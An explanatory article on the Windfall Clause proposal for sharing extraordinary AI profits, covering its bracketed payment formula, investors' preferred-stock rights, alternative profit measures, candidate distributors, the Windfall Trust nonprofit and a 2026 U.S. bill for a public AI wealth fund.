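# The Windfall Clause and investors' rights in AI companies

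## What the Windfall Clause is, and what investors in an AI company own

The Windfall Clause is a proposal for sharing the wealth that artificial intelligence (AI) might create. A company that builds AI would sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits it might someday make, long before it had any real prospect of making them. Researchers at the University of Oxford set out the proposal in full in 2020. The money would come from profits that otherwise belong to the company's shareholders, so the promise has to be compatible with their existing rights. Investors in young technology companies usually buy preferred stock rather than ordinary shares, which entitles them to be paid before the founders and employees if the company is sold or closes.

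### Where the idea came from

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered what would follow if machines surpassed people in almost every kind of thinking. Near the end he proposed the common good principle, under which anyone who builds such a machine should do so for the good of everyone, guided by moral ideals that most people hold. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28* summarise why he wanted agreement early. People accept a sharing rule more easily when they don't yet know who will come out ahead, and so can't tell whether they would lose out under it. The drawback is that few people think the subject is worth negotiating over so early.

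Bostrom wrote that a company could satisfy the principle by letting shareholders have all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and giving any excess to humanity. He expected this promise to cost almost nothing, because any one company was so unlikely to reach the ceiling that its managers and investors would ignore the possibility.

Similar statements multiplied over the next few years. *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) lists several from codes of ethics for computing and AI, including one that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Some express little more than a wish that a few internet giants should not take everything, while others extend the benefit to all people. None of them specifies how much should be paid, who should pay it or who should receive it.

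Bostrom's clause could have supplied those details, but a legal doubt delayed it. His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were unsure whether company directors, who owe duties to the company and its shareholders, could lawfully promise to give so much away. O'Keefe said in the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020) that he researched the question as an intern in the summer of 2018, concluded that directors could, and kept working on the clause. A short conference paper appeared in 2019 and the full report in 2020. OpenAI, which might one day be asked to make such a promise, helped fund the report, and O'Keefe was working there by the time it came out.

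### What a company would be promising

*The Windfall Clause*, a conference paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), defines the clause as an "ex ante" commitment to "donate" a significant part of any "windfall". Each of the three quoted terms has a particular meaning.

"Ex ante" is Latin for "beforehand". The promise should be in force before any company has a serious prospect of the profits. A company that already expected them would be giving up something valuable, so its directors would have far less reason to agree.

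To "donate" means, roughly, to use the money to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to any harm from the AI that generated it. The full report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), describes a contract between the signatory, which is the company that makes the promise, and the distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. Once the profits arrive, the signatory owes the payment, so the word "donate" can mislead by suggesting a gift that the giver may withhold.

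"Windfall" means profits that a company could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI, one big enough to transform the economy. As an indicative threshold, O'Keefe and colleagues use yearly profits, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe put the scale at trillions of dollars a year. Research for the 2020 report found no company in history that had reached the 1% threshold.

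A company could meet one definition but not the other. An oil company might earn more than 1% of gross world product without AI, and an AI company might transform the economy while competition kept its profits modest. Outsiders can check the numerical threshold against published accounts, whereas they could argue for years over which profits a breakthrough had caused. Setting the threshold as a share of the world economy also keeps it sensible over time, since a profit that seems huge today might be ordinary in an economy several times the size. A formula called the Windfall Function would then determine how much a company owed on its profits, at rates that rise in steps as income tax rates do.

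### The problem, and how sure the proposers were

By default, profits on that scale would go to shareholders. O'Keefe attributed this to the role of companies in society as "primarily vehicles for generating returns to investors", and explicitly not to greed. The companies most likely to develop advanced AI are in a small number of countries, and even there, only a small group of people are heavily invested in them. On this view, the problem does not depend on mass unemployment, because the gains could go to very few people even if most people kept their jobs.

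O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons to expect such concentration. Automation may shift income from wages to the owners of capital, and relatively few people own much capital. One or a few sellers already tend to dominate digital industries. If an AI system can apply what it learns in one field to another, a company active in many fields has an advantage over specialists. They fear that concentrated wealth would do less good than widely shared wealth, because an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. They also fear that a handful of shareholders could gain political influence that lasts a very long time.

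Economists disagree about these possibilities. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that if abilities prove hard to transfer between fields, AI could produce a separate monopoly in each industry rather than one global giant. They argue that the Clause makes sense even if a windfall is unlikely, because a signatory owes little or nothing unless one comes. That is a fair defence of the cost, but it also shows how few situations the Clause covers. If AI destroyed many jobs while the profits spread across hundreds of companies, each company might fall below the threshold, leaving the distributor almost nothing to spend. They accept that such cases need other measures. They also leave aside who should control advanced AI, since the Clause would share out the profits but leave the technology in private hands.

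The 2020 report says its authors are "not very confident" that anyone ought to adopt the Clause, all things considered, though they thought it promising enough to study further. The conference paper says it does not offer a "bullet-proof solution". When the Future of Life Institute asked O'Keefe why the world needs a Windfall Clause, he did not accept the premise and called the Clause one mechanism that might help.

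### What the shareholders own

A share in a company gives its holder a set of rights defined by the company's charter. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is a public document. In the simplest company, it creates one class of shares, common stock, which founders and employees usually hold. Common stock normally carries one vote per share and a claim to whatever remains after all prior claims are paid, which may be anything from nothing to nearly everything.

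Venture capital investors, who fund young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large, generally buy convertible preferred stock instead. Bartlett (2023) explains why in *Standardization and Innovation in Venture Capital Contracting*. If the company does well, the investors can convert their preferred shares into common stock and take their percentage of its value. If it does badly, they keep the preferred shares and rely on the protections they negotiated. A company typically raises money in several rounds and creates a new series of preferred stock in each, with its own price.

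The most important protection here is the liquidation preference, a sum that preferred holders receive before common holders get anything. It is a multiple of what the investors paid, most often one times. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) describes non-participating preferred stock as the most common kind. Investors who hold it must choose between the preference and what they would get as common holders. Investors with participating preferred stock take the preference first and then share in the rest.

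"Liquidation" covers more than bankruptcy. Charters usually treat certain transactions, called deemed liquidation events, as though they wound the company up. These include a merger that transfers most of the voting power and a sale of substantially all the assets. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* adds an exclusive licence of substantially all the assets and a deal in which a buyer hires the key staff without buying the company.

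Most American start-ups write these rules in much the same words, following a free model charter from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body. Bartlett, who has served on the committee that drafts the NVCA's model documents, examined nearly 5,000 charters from "Series A" rounds, traditionally the first large sale of preferred stock to venture investors. The share that followed the model rose from under 3% in 2004 to nearly 85% in 2022. The figures do not cover later rounds. A large AI company may bargain for different terms in those rounds, though they tend to copy earlier ones.

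In addition to the charter, there are investor agreements, which are private contracts that the company, its investors and its main holders of common stock sign in a funding round. Gunderson Dettmer's *Venture Financing Process* (2024), a guide from a law firm that specialises in start-ups, lists four: one for the purchase of the shares, one for investors' rights to information and to join later rounds, one for founders' sales of shares, and one for how shareholders will vote. Delaware law, which governs most of these companies, requires the shareholders' consent to amend the charter.

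### Ten million dollars for a fifth of a company

Suppose investors pay $10 million for 20% of a company. They receive non-participating preferred stock with a preference equal to the amount they invested. Founders and employees hold the other 80% as common stock, and the company has no debts. A buyer then acquires the whole company. Under NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the investors receive either the price they paid or what their shares would be worth as common stock, whichever is greater. If the sale brings in less than $10 million, the investors divide all of it among themselves.

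| Sale price | Full preference | 20% as common stock | Investors take | Common holders take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $10 million | $1.6 million | $8 million | nothing |
| $30 million | $10 million | $6 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $500 million | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million | $400 million |

If the company sells for $8 million, the investors take the entire price and still lose $2 million. If it sells for $30 million, converting to common shares would give them a fifth of the price, or $6 million, so they keep their preferred shares and get their $10 million back. If it sells for $500 million, a fifth is $100 million, ten times their preference, so they convert.

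Investors receive more by converting to common stock once the price exceeds $50 million, because 20% of the price is then more than their $10 million preference. Between $10 million and $50 million, every additional dollar goes to the common holders. Above $50 million, the two groups share the whole price in proportion to their holdings. In general, if *S* is the money available to shareholders, *L* the preference and *a* the investors' fraction of the company, the investors receive the smaller of *S* and max(*L*, *aS*), and they receive more by converting once *S* exceeds *L*/*a*.

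These figures depend on the terms. With participating stock, the investors would get $14 million from the $30 million sale, which is their $10 million plus a fifth of the remaining $20 million. With a non-participating preference of two times their money, they would get $20 million from the same sale and would not convert until the price passed $100 million. Gunderson Dettmer's *Bridging a Valuation Divide* warns founders about higher multiples, because they widen the range of prices at which common stock receives nothing. The calculation is more complicated with several series of preferred stock, because what one series would gain by converting depends on which others convert, so all the choices have to be worked out together.

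Creditors are paid before any shareholder. In the model charter, the preference on a winding-up covers only assets "available for distribution to its stockholders", meaning what is left after the company pays its debts. If the company in the example owed a bank $5 million and a buyer paid $8 million for the whole business, $3 million would be left for the shareholders, and the investors would take all of it.

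Shareholders can also receive profits as dividends, without any sale. Under the NVCA model, the company may not pay a cash dividend on common stock unless preferred holders receive at least as much as they would have after converting to common. The drafters say this rule seldom matters, since most venture-backed companies have no spare cash to distribute. The rule would matter a great deal in a company earning 1% of gross world product.

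In such a company a $10 million preference would be negligible, and investors would rely on their percentage of the profits, just as the founders do. Any payment under the Clause would reduce what both groups share. In the small example, if $50 million of the $500 million went to a distributor first, the investors' fifth would fall from $100 million to $90 million, and their preference would not make up the difference. Real windfalls would be thousands of times larger. A liquidation preference protects investors when a company does badly, as in the $8 million sale, where the Clause would pay nothing because it applies only when a company does extraordinarily well.

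## How much a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues offer one version of the Windfall Function as an illustration and expect that a better one might look quite different. The company would take its pre-tax profits for the year, including those of its subsidiaries, and divide them by gross world product (GWP) for the same year, using the estimate of an agreed body such as the World Bank. It would then apply these rates:

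| Part of profits, as a share of GWP | Rate owed on that part |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. If a company's profits rise from 0.9% to 1.1% of GWP, it pays 20% on the last 0.1% of GWP and still pays 1% or nothing on the rest.

Let *p* be the company's profits divided by GWP, and *w* the payment divided by GWP. Then:

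*w* = 0.01 × max(0, *p* − 0.001) + 0.19 × max(0, *p* − 0.01) + 0.30 × max(0, *p* − 0.1)

The expression max(0, …) makes each term zero until profits pass its threshold. Above 1% of GWP, the rates of 1% and 19% add up to 20%. Above 10% of GWP, a further 30% brings the total to 50%.

A company whose profits equal 2% of gross world product (GWP) would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP. It would owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, which comes to 0.009% of GWP, and 20% of its profits between 1% and 2% of GWP, which comes to 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, about a tenth of the company's profits.

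O'Keefe and colleagues also give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion, according to an OECD forecast. Both sums are in 2010 dollars, and they chose the profit figure only to keep the arithmetic simple. The company would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). It would pay $488.12 billion in total and keep more than $4.5 trillion before tax.

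Profits in the lower brackets are still charged at the lower rates, so the share of its total profits that a company owes stays well below the top rate. A company earning 1% of GWP would owe 0.9% of its profits, one earning 10% would owe 18%, and one earning 20% would owe 34%. O'Keefe and colleagues chose the 1% rate to resemble what a typical large American company gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate income tax rate, so they compare the Clause to "a second layer of taxation".

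A signatory would still owe ordinary taxes. If its tax rate were 20% and it couldn't deduct the windfall payment from its taxable income, it would keep 60 cents of each extra dollar in the illustrative Function's 20% bracket and 30 cents in the 50% bracket. The Function doesn't adjust for taxes, but in their conference paper O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a Clause could release a company from its obligations if those obligations and its taxes together exceeded some reasonable limit.

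### What the design rules out

O'Keefe and colleagues set six aims for any Windfall Function. One is transparency, which means that outsiders can easily check whether a company has paid what it owes. This excludes formulas that depend on private information or opinion. It also counts against a rate that rises along a smooth curve, because fewer people could follow the calculation. Courts are also more likely to enforce plain terms.

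The Windfall Clause measures profits against GWP so that the threshold for a windfall grows with the world economy. This rules out a fixed threshold such as Bostrom's trillion dollars a year. In the 2060 example, a trillion dollars would be less than 0.4% of GWP, far too little to count as a windfall.

To be adequate, the payments have to be large enough to make a real difference to the unemployment or inequality that the Clause is supposed to address. If the 1% rate applied to all profits above 0.1% of GWP, the company in the 2060 example would pay about $47 billion, less than a tenth of what it owes under the brackets.

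Competitiveness, by contrast, favours a smaller obligation. A company that signs shouldn't lose its market to one that didn't, or have to cut its investment to unacceptably low levels. That rules out heavy charges on companies still competing for market position. O'Keefe and colleagues defend the 20% rate by arguing that any company regularly earning more than 1% of GWP must already be extremely competitive. The defence is weaker if two companies reach that size together and only one has signed. If each earned 2% of GWP, the company that hadn't signed would have an extra tenth of its profits to spend on research every year.

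The 1% bracket serves the aim of pre-windfall commitment, which requires the Function to start charging before a windfall arrives. Small early payments would get the company used to paying and let the distributor settle its procedures while little money was at stake. They would also be evidence that the company had meant to be bound, in case it later argued otherwise. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a duty to pay so early may deter some companies from signing.

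Incentive alignment means that a company must always be better off earning more, so the total owed can't jump at a threshold. If, in the 2060 example, a company passing 1% of GWP had to pay 20% of all its profits, it would owe $24 billion on profits just under $2.68 trillion and $536 billion on profits just over that. It would have to earn about $3.32 trillion to keep as much as it did just below the threshold. Between those two figures, it would do better to waste enough money to bring its profits back under the threshold. Under the brackets, it always keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax.

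Even with the brackets, companies would still be tempted to hold profits down. A dollar of needless spending costs shareholders 99 cents when profits are just below 1% of GWP, but only 80 cents when they are just above it, because the other 20 cents would have gone to the distributor. More brackets with smaller steps would make this change more gradual but the schedule more complicated.

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider lower rates for companies that already have good prospects when they sign. The same promise costs such a company more on average, because it is more likely to have to pay. Lower rates might persuade the leading companies to join, but the distributor would then receive less from the companies most likely to earn a windfall.

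### The brackets today

In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company that earned more than 0.1% of GWP, the state oil company Saudi Aramco. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06%. O'Keefe and colleagues also wrote that no company yet earned enough to owe anything, which seems inconsistent with Aramco's place in the 1% bracket.

World output in 2026 will be about $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). At that level of output, the 1% bracket begins at yearly profits of $128 billion, the 20% bracket at $1.28 trillion and the 50% bracket at $12.8 trillion.

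NVIDIA, which designs the chips that many AI companies use, has passed the lowest of these thresholds. In February, NVIDIA (2026) reported pre-tax profit of $50.4 billion for the quarter to January 2026. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported $141.4 billion for the next two quarters combined. For the quarter to October, it reported operating income of $77.5 billion, which is similar to pre-tax profit but excludes interest and investment gains. The four quarters total about $269 billion, or 0.21% of GWP.

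The table compares these four quarters with NVIDIA's two previous financial years, which end in January. For those years, it uses world output for 2024 and 2025 from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The last two rows overlap by one quarter.

| Twelve months to | Pre-tax profit | GWP | Profit as a share of GWP | Payment owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $84.0 billion | $111.6 trillion | 0.075% | nothing |
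| January 2026 | $141.5 billion | $118.2 trillion | 0.12% | $0.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $269.3 billion | $128 trillion | 0.21% | $1.4 billion |

The Clause would have little effect on a company in this bracket. A payment of $1.4 billion is about 0.5% of NVIDIA's profits for the year. In the latest quarter alone, NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders through dividends and share buybacks.

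Any other company with profits between $128 billion and $1.28 trillion would likewise owe 1% of its profits above $128 billion. A company earning $200 billion would owe $720 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop AI models, would owe nothing for any year in which they made a loss or earned less than $128 billion before tax.

To reach the 20% bracket, NVIDIA would have to earn nearly five times as much as it does now. Its profits as a share of GWP have almost tripled in 21 months, and at that pace it would get there in under three years. Few companies keep up such growth, so this is not a forecast. O'Keefe and colleagues expected a company to gain significant experience of small payments before it owed large ones, but at NVIDIA's recent pace that experience might amount to four or five payments.

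O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine any company reaching the 50% bracket. Even with a profit margin of 20%, which they considered unusually high, a company would need sales equal to half of GWP. NVIDIA's operating income is now 67% of its revenue. At that margin, a company would need sales of about 15% of GWP, or some $19 trillion a year, which is nearly as much as China's entire output. That is still a remote prospect, but less remote than it seemed in 2020.

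All these thresholds depend on how economists convert other currencies into dollars. In April, the IMF put world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion using market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion using purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. With the higher figure, NVIDIA would owe less than $0.5 billion.

The choice of how to measure gross world product matters far more at windfall levels. A company earning $2 trillion would owe about $159 billion if the contract used market exchange rates, which put it in the 20% bracket, and about $18 billion if the contract used purchasing power parity, which puts it in the 1% bracket. A Clause that referred only to "gross world product" would invite the kind of costly dispute that transparency is supposed to prevent.

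### Profit as the measure

A company has much control over the profit it reports. A laboratory that spends all its revenue on research and rented computing power reports no profit, so it would owe nothing under the Clause, no matter how large it was.

Buying data centres reduces profit more slowly than spending on research does. Companies normally deduct research spending at once but spread the cost of buildings and machines over the years in which they use them, a process called depreciation. In the half-year to July 2026, NVIDIA deducted $13.4 billion for research and development. It also spent $4.4 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets such as patents, but it deducted $2.1 billion for the gradual loss in value of all such assets, old and new.

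Consider a company with revenue of $2 trillion and running costs of $400 billion, which leaves $1.6 trillion to invest or keep. Assume that data centres last five years and that the company deducts a fifth of their cost each year. With GWP at $128 trillion, the payment for the first year would be:

| What the company does with the $1.6 trillion | Pre-tax profit | Payment owed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of it | $1.6 trillion | $75.5 billion |
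| Spends $1.5 trillion on data centres | $1.3 trillion | $15.5 billion |
| Spends $1.5 trillion on research and rented computing | $100 billion | nothing |

A company that buys data centres and one that pays for research would each have $100 billion in cash left, but at first only the buyer of data centres would owe anything. If it spent $1.5 trillion on data centres every year, then by the fifth year it would be deducting a fifth of the cost of each of five years' purchases, or $1.5 trillion in total. Its profit would fall to $100 billion and its payment to zero. Depreciation therefore only delays the effect of heavy investment on profit, unless the spending keeps growing.

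O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a signatory might make unnecessary purchases to keep its profits down. Competition could also keep profits down, even if the company isn't trying to avoid the Clause, because a company racing its rivals has good reason to reinvest what it earns. The Clause even has to allow this reinvestment to meet its aim of keeping signatories competitive.

Shareholders don't have to wait for dividends to gain from a company's future profits. If investors expect enormous profits in ten years' time, the share price rises now, and the present owners could become immensely rich by selling while the distributor received nothing. This weakens the argument that there is nothing yet to share because money spent on data centres hasn't gone to the shareholders, and that the company will have to report profits eventually if it is to pay large dividends. If concentrated wealth is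 the problem, profit is a late measure of it, and may hardly reflect it at all in a company that never stops expanding.

Profit can also overstate what a company has available to pay. In the same half-year, NVIDIA's pre-tax profit included $23.7 billion of gains on shares it held in other companies. It sold only $7.2 billion of shares in that time, so most of the gain was a rise in the value of shares it still owned. A boom in AI companies' share prices could therefore increase what a signatory holding those shares owed before it had received any cash from the gain.

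The illustrative Function also treats each year separately, so a company with uneven profits would pay more. Suppose GWP is $128 trillion and two companies each earn $2.56 trillion over two years. If one earns half in each year, it stays at the top of the 1% bracket and pays $23 billion in total. If the other earns all of it in the second year, it pays about $268 billion. A company that makes a breakthrough is likely to have years of losses followed by sudden success. A Function based on average profits over several years would treat the two companies more evenly, but the distributor would have to wait longer for its money.

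### Market value as the measure

O'Keefe and colleagues describe market capitalisation, the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, as an "especially promising" alternative to profit. They think it is harder for a company to push down without upsetting its shareholders. A manager can reduce this year's profit by spending more on research, which may please investors, but could reduce market capitalisation only by persuading them that the company was worth less. Market capitalisation would also cover a laboratory that reinvests everything, because the share price reflects the profits that investors expect later.

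The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that a company could owe money in a year when it made no profit. Suppose a Clause required a yearly payment of 1% of any market value above $5 trillion. A company worth $8 trillion would owe $30 billion even if it was losing money, and would have to find the cash by borrowing, selling new shares or cutting its research. If its value then fell to $4 trillion, it would have paid for a windfall that never came. If its value stayed high, it would pay again each year on the same expected profits until those profits arrived. Paying in shares would remove the need for cash.

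A company can also lower its market value in a way shareholders would welcome, by paying dividends or buying back its own shares. Its total value falls by roughly the amount it pays out, but the shareholders lose nothing because they now hold the cash. In the half-year to July 2026, NVIDIA spent $39 billion on its own shares and $6.3 billion on dividends, neither of which reduced its profit. A Clause based on market value would have to add such payments back, or a company could stay below the threshold by handing money to its shareholders.

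A private company's shares have no daily market price. Outsiders usually estimate the company's value from the price investors paid in the latest funding round. That price is for preferred stock, so applying it to common stock too tends to overstate the company's value. The Clause would need either an independent valuation or a rule that postponed the calculation until the company listed its shares on a stock exchange. Postponement could let early investors sell before the company owed anything.

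The brackets would also have to change, because market value is an amount at one moment, while profit and GWP are amounts per year. If investors valued a company at 20 times its pre-tax profit, profits of 1% of GWP would correspond to a market value of 20% of GWP. But that multiple varies between companies and changes with investors' expectations, so no single multiple would convert the profit brackets into equivalent market-value brackets.

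A Clause could combine the two measures by calculating the debt from market value but postponing payment until the company had profits to pay it from. This would protect a company short of cash and still record an obligation while its shareholders were growing rich. But the unpaid debt might grow for years, and anyone buying new shares would have to allow for it in the price.

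## Who would receive the money and who would decide how it is spent

Whichever measure a Clause used, the signatory would owe its payments to a distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors and said the eventual system might use one or more of them, or something else. They wanted a distributor to do as much good as possible with each dollar, resist improper influence, give people everywhere some say, and be acceptable to the companies. These aims can conflict. The most cost-effective charitable projects are mostly in the poorest countries, so a distributor that considered only cost-effectiveness would spend nothing on most of the world's people, who might well object.

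In all three sketches, the distributor could sue a company that failed to pay. The sketches differ on who could sue the distributor if it misspent the money.

### A fund run by experts

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would work like a very large grant-making charity. Its managers, experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, would award grants to the projects that evidence suggests do the most for human welfare. In the 2060 example, where a company owes $488.12 billion for the year, the managers would have to give away more than $1.3 billion a day.

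Governments and companies would have strong reasons to pressure people with that much money to give away. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that several managers, who come from and live in different countries, approve each grant by secret vote. No manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. The size of each grant would also be capped, so that anyone who corrupted a single manager would gain little.

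Another proposal is to pay a bonus to managers whose grants buy the most years of healthy life per dollar, as estimated by an independent auditor. To qualify, managers would have to give away a minimum sum. Otherwise, they could raise their average by funding a few excellent projects and leaving the rest of the money unspent. The bonus would still favour projects with quick, measurable results over slow ones such as basic research.

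In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who calls it "contract plaintiffs". The charity's charter gives a named outsider the right to inspect its work and to sue its managers if they stray from its purpose. If the fund's managers gave a billion dollars to a friend's company, for instance, the outsider could take them to court. The outsider has to be independent of the managers, who would prefer someone lenient, so the charter would have to specify in advance who chooses and pays the outsider.

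The company would gain publicity. The fund might have to give the company videos and reports about successful projects, and might even require grant recipients to credit the company. That requirement conflicts with the fund's purpose, because a clinic that refused to advertise a technology company would lose its grant no matter how many lives it saved.

### A trust for everyone alive

Under the Windfall Trust, trustees would hold the money for the equal benefit of every living person, or perhaps every adult. They could pay it out or invest some of it for later generations. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the law would treat such a trust as a charity and how trustees would administer it for billions of beneficiaries.

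Trustees owe legal duties to their beneficiaries, so in principle anyone in the world could sue them for breaching those duties. But each person would have a few dollars at stake, far less than the cost of a lawyer. The trust would probably need a contract plaintiff too, or a way for beneficiaries to sue as a group.

Trustees who must pay out equal shares have fewer opportunities for corruption than managers who choose which projects to fund. The greater danger is that the government of the country where the trust is based seizes the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up trusts in several countries, with a way to stop payments to any that become corrupt.

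Everyone would have some reason to think well of the company, since they would all benefit. Its investors might also get some money back, because the trust could offer to buy the company or its assets, perhaps after a vote of the beneficiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues count this as an attraction for companies. Whether a purchase was good for the beneficiaries would depend on the price, since a trust that overpaid would be returning windfall money to the shareholders.

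### Teams that put AI to work

The AI for Good Fund would spend the money on applying AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which set targets on poverty, health, the environment and other matters. An Oversight Body would divide the money among teams called pods, each working in a field such as health sciences or infrastructure. A pod could hire researchers, collect data and pay for computing power. A pod for people who had lost their jobs to automation could pay them to study or to help in their communities, and might not use AI at all.

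National governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would share the seats on the Oversight Body. It could release money only to pods, which would choose their own projects. It could also open, merge and close pods according to their results. A contract plaintiff could challenge the Oversight Body in court.

The signatory would be much more involved with the money here, since it could help govern the fund and supply the pods with AI. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the public to dislike seeing pods pay the company, so they suggest that the company donate its services and subtract their value from what it owes, provided that a pod has asked for them. They admit that the economic effect is the same. The services would need to be valued carefully, because a company that could claim $10 billion for computing that cost it $3 billion to provide would settle $10 billion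 of its debt for $3 billion.

### Forty-nine dollars each

If ten billion people shared the $488.12 billion equally, each would receive about $49 a year, or 13 cents a day, in 2010 dollars. World output in the same example averages $26,800 a person. The table applies the illustrative Windfall Function to other levels of profit, keeping world output at $268 trillion.

| Company's yearly profits | Payment owed | Equal share for ten billion people | Share if only the poorest billion receive it |
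|---|---|---|---|
| $2.68 trillion (1% of GWP) | $24 billion | $2.41 | $24 |
| $5 trillion | $488 billion | $49 | $488 |
| $26.8 trillion (10% of GWP) | $4.8 trillion | $485 | $4,848 |
| $53.6 trillion (20% of GWP) | $18.2 trillion | $1,825 | $18,248 |

An equal payment would come close to a basic income only if one company earned at least a tenth of world output. For smaller windfalls, the case for targeting is strong. An extra $488 a year would raise the income of someone living on $2 a day by two-thirds, while $49 would raise it by only 7%. A grant-making fund could also pay for things no one can buy with $49, such as a vaccine trial.

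With equal payments, nobody would have to identify the poorest billion people, many of whom live in countries with poor records of income. People in the countries where AI companies are based would also receive something, which is a political advantage because the Clause depends on those countries' courts and legislatures. But few people there would make much effort to defend a payment of $49. A compromise would be to share half the money equally and give the other half to the poorest billion, who would then receive about $268 each while everyone else received $24.

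Trustees who wanted the payments to last would have to start with even smaller ones. If they invested everything the company paid and distributed only a 5% yearly return, each person would receive $2.44 in the first year, and the yearly payment would take 20 years of company contributions to reach $49. The trust could then keep paying even if the company's profits collapsed.

### The nonprofit called the Windfall Trust

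A nonprofit has since taken the universal trust's name. The Future of Life Institute described the original ambition as a fund in which everyone born on earth would have a share. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the early plan was to set up legal entities that could receive money under a Windfall Clause. The candidates included a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company limited by guarantee and a waqf, a perpetual endowment under Islamic law.

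In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, one of the nonprofit's founding researchers, develops the idea into a "global dividend" of regular payments to individuals. The payments would begin in the poorest communities and reach more people as the money grew. This would avoid spreading a small fund too thinly, though people in richer countries might wait a long time for their first payment. Yelizarova considers the dividend owed to people because companies build AI on public data and accumulated human knowledge.

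The strength of that claim would depend on the law behind it. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000, but they do not own the fund, and the state can cut the payment when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. Yelizarova wants people to have a lasting claim like that of the Cherokee members. She also warns against handing out shares that people don't understand. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state-owned companies in the 1990s, many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became extremely rich.

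Yelizarova thinks the original Windfall Clause is probably insufficient, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. She considers three other sources of money: shares in the companies likely to gain most, charges on businesses that replace many workers with AI, and national taxes that governments would share with an international fund. Each has its own difficulty. Buying shares early, for example, requires predicting which companies will profit.

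The organisation's recent work mostly involves advising governments rather than holding money on behalf of everyone alive. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator", and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for governments facing large-scale job losses.

### A tax of half the company

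On 18 June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that would give the American public half ownership of the largest AI companies. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

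Each company would pay the tax once, in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would give the Treasury 100 new ones. The Treasury would then own half the company, and a founder's 10% stake would fall to 5%. The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, preferred as well as common, regardless of the rules in the company's charter on issuing shares.

Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Suppose the company with 200 shares wanted to sell a new investor a 10% stake. It would issue 25 shares to the investor and 25 to the Treasury, making 250 in all. The Treasury would still hold half, while the earlier private owners' stake would fall from 50% to 40%. Without the matching rule, their stake would fall only to 45%.

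A commission of seven members would manage the fund. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies covered, or work for any of them within five years of leaving the commission. They would vote the public's shares, publish a record of their votes every quarter and place representatives on each company's board. Those representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the other shareholders, who could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone.

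Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly dividend of 5% of the fund could pay every American more than $1,000. The fund could raise the required $350 billion a year only from the companies' dividends or by selling shares. Companies that reinvest all their earnings pay no dividends, and under the bill no distribution can require the fund to sell shares. Congress would also have to authorise the spending and could put the money into health care, education or housing instead, so Americans, like Alaskans, would have no guaranteed payment.

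Critics object mainly to the government's power over the companies. In *An End to AI Competition*, the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, predicts that politics would replace commercial judgement and that companies would use their government directors to win contracts or keep out competitors. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every government director has the same goals. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) objects that the government would have an incentive to prevent the companies from failing. The bill bars the fund from rescuing them, but Congress could still do so with other money.

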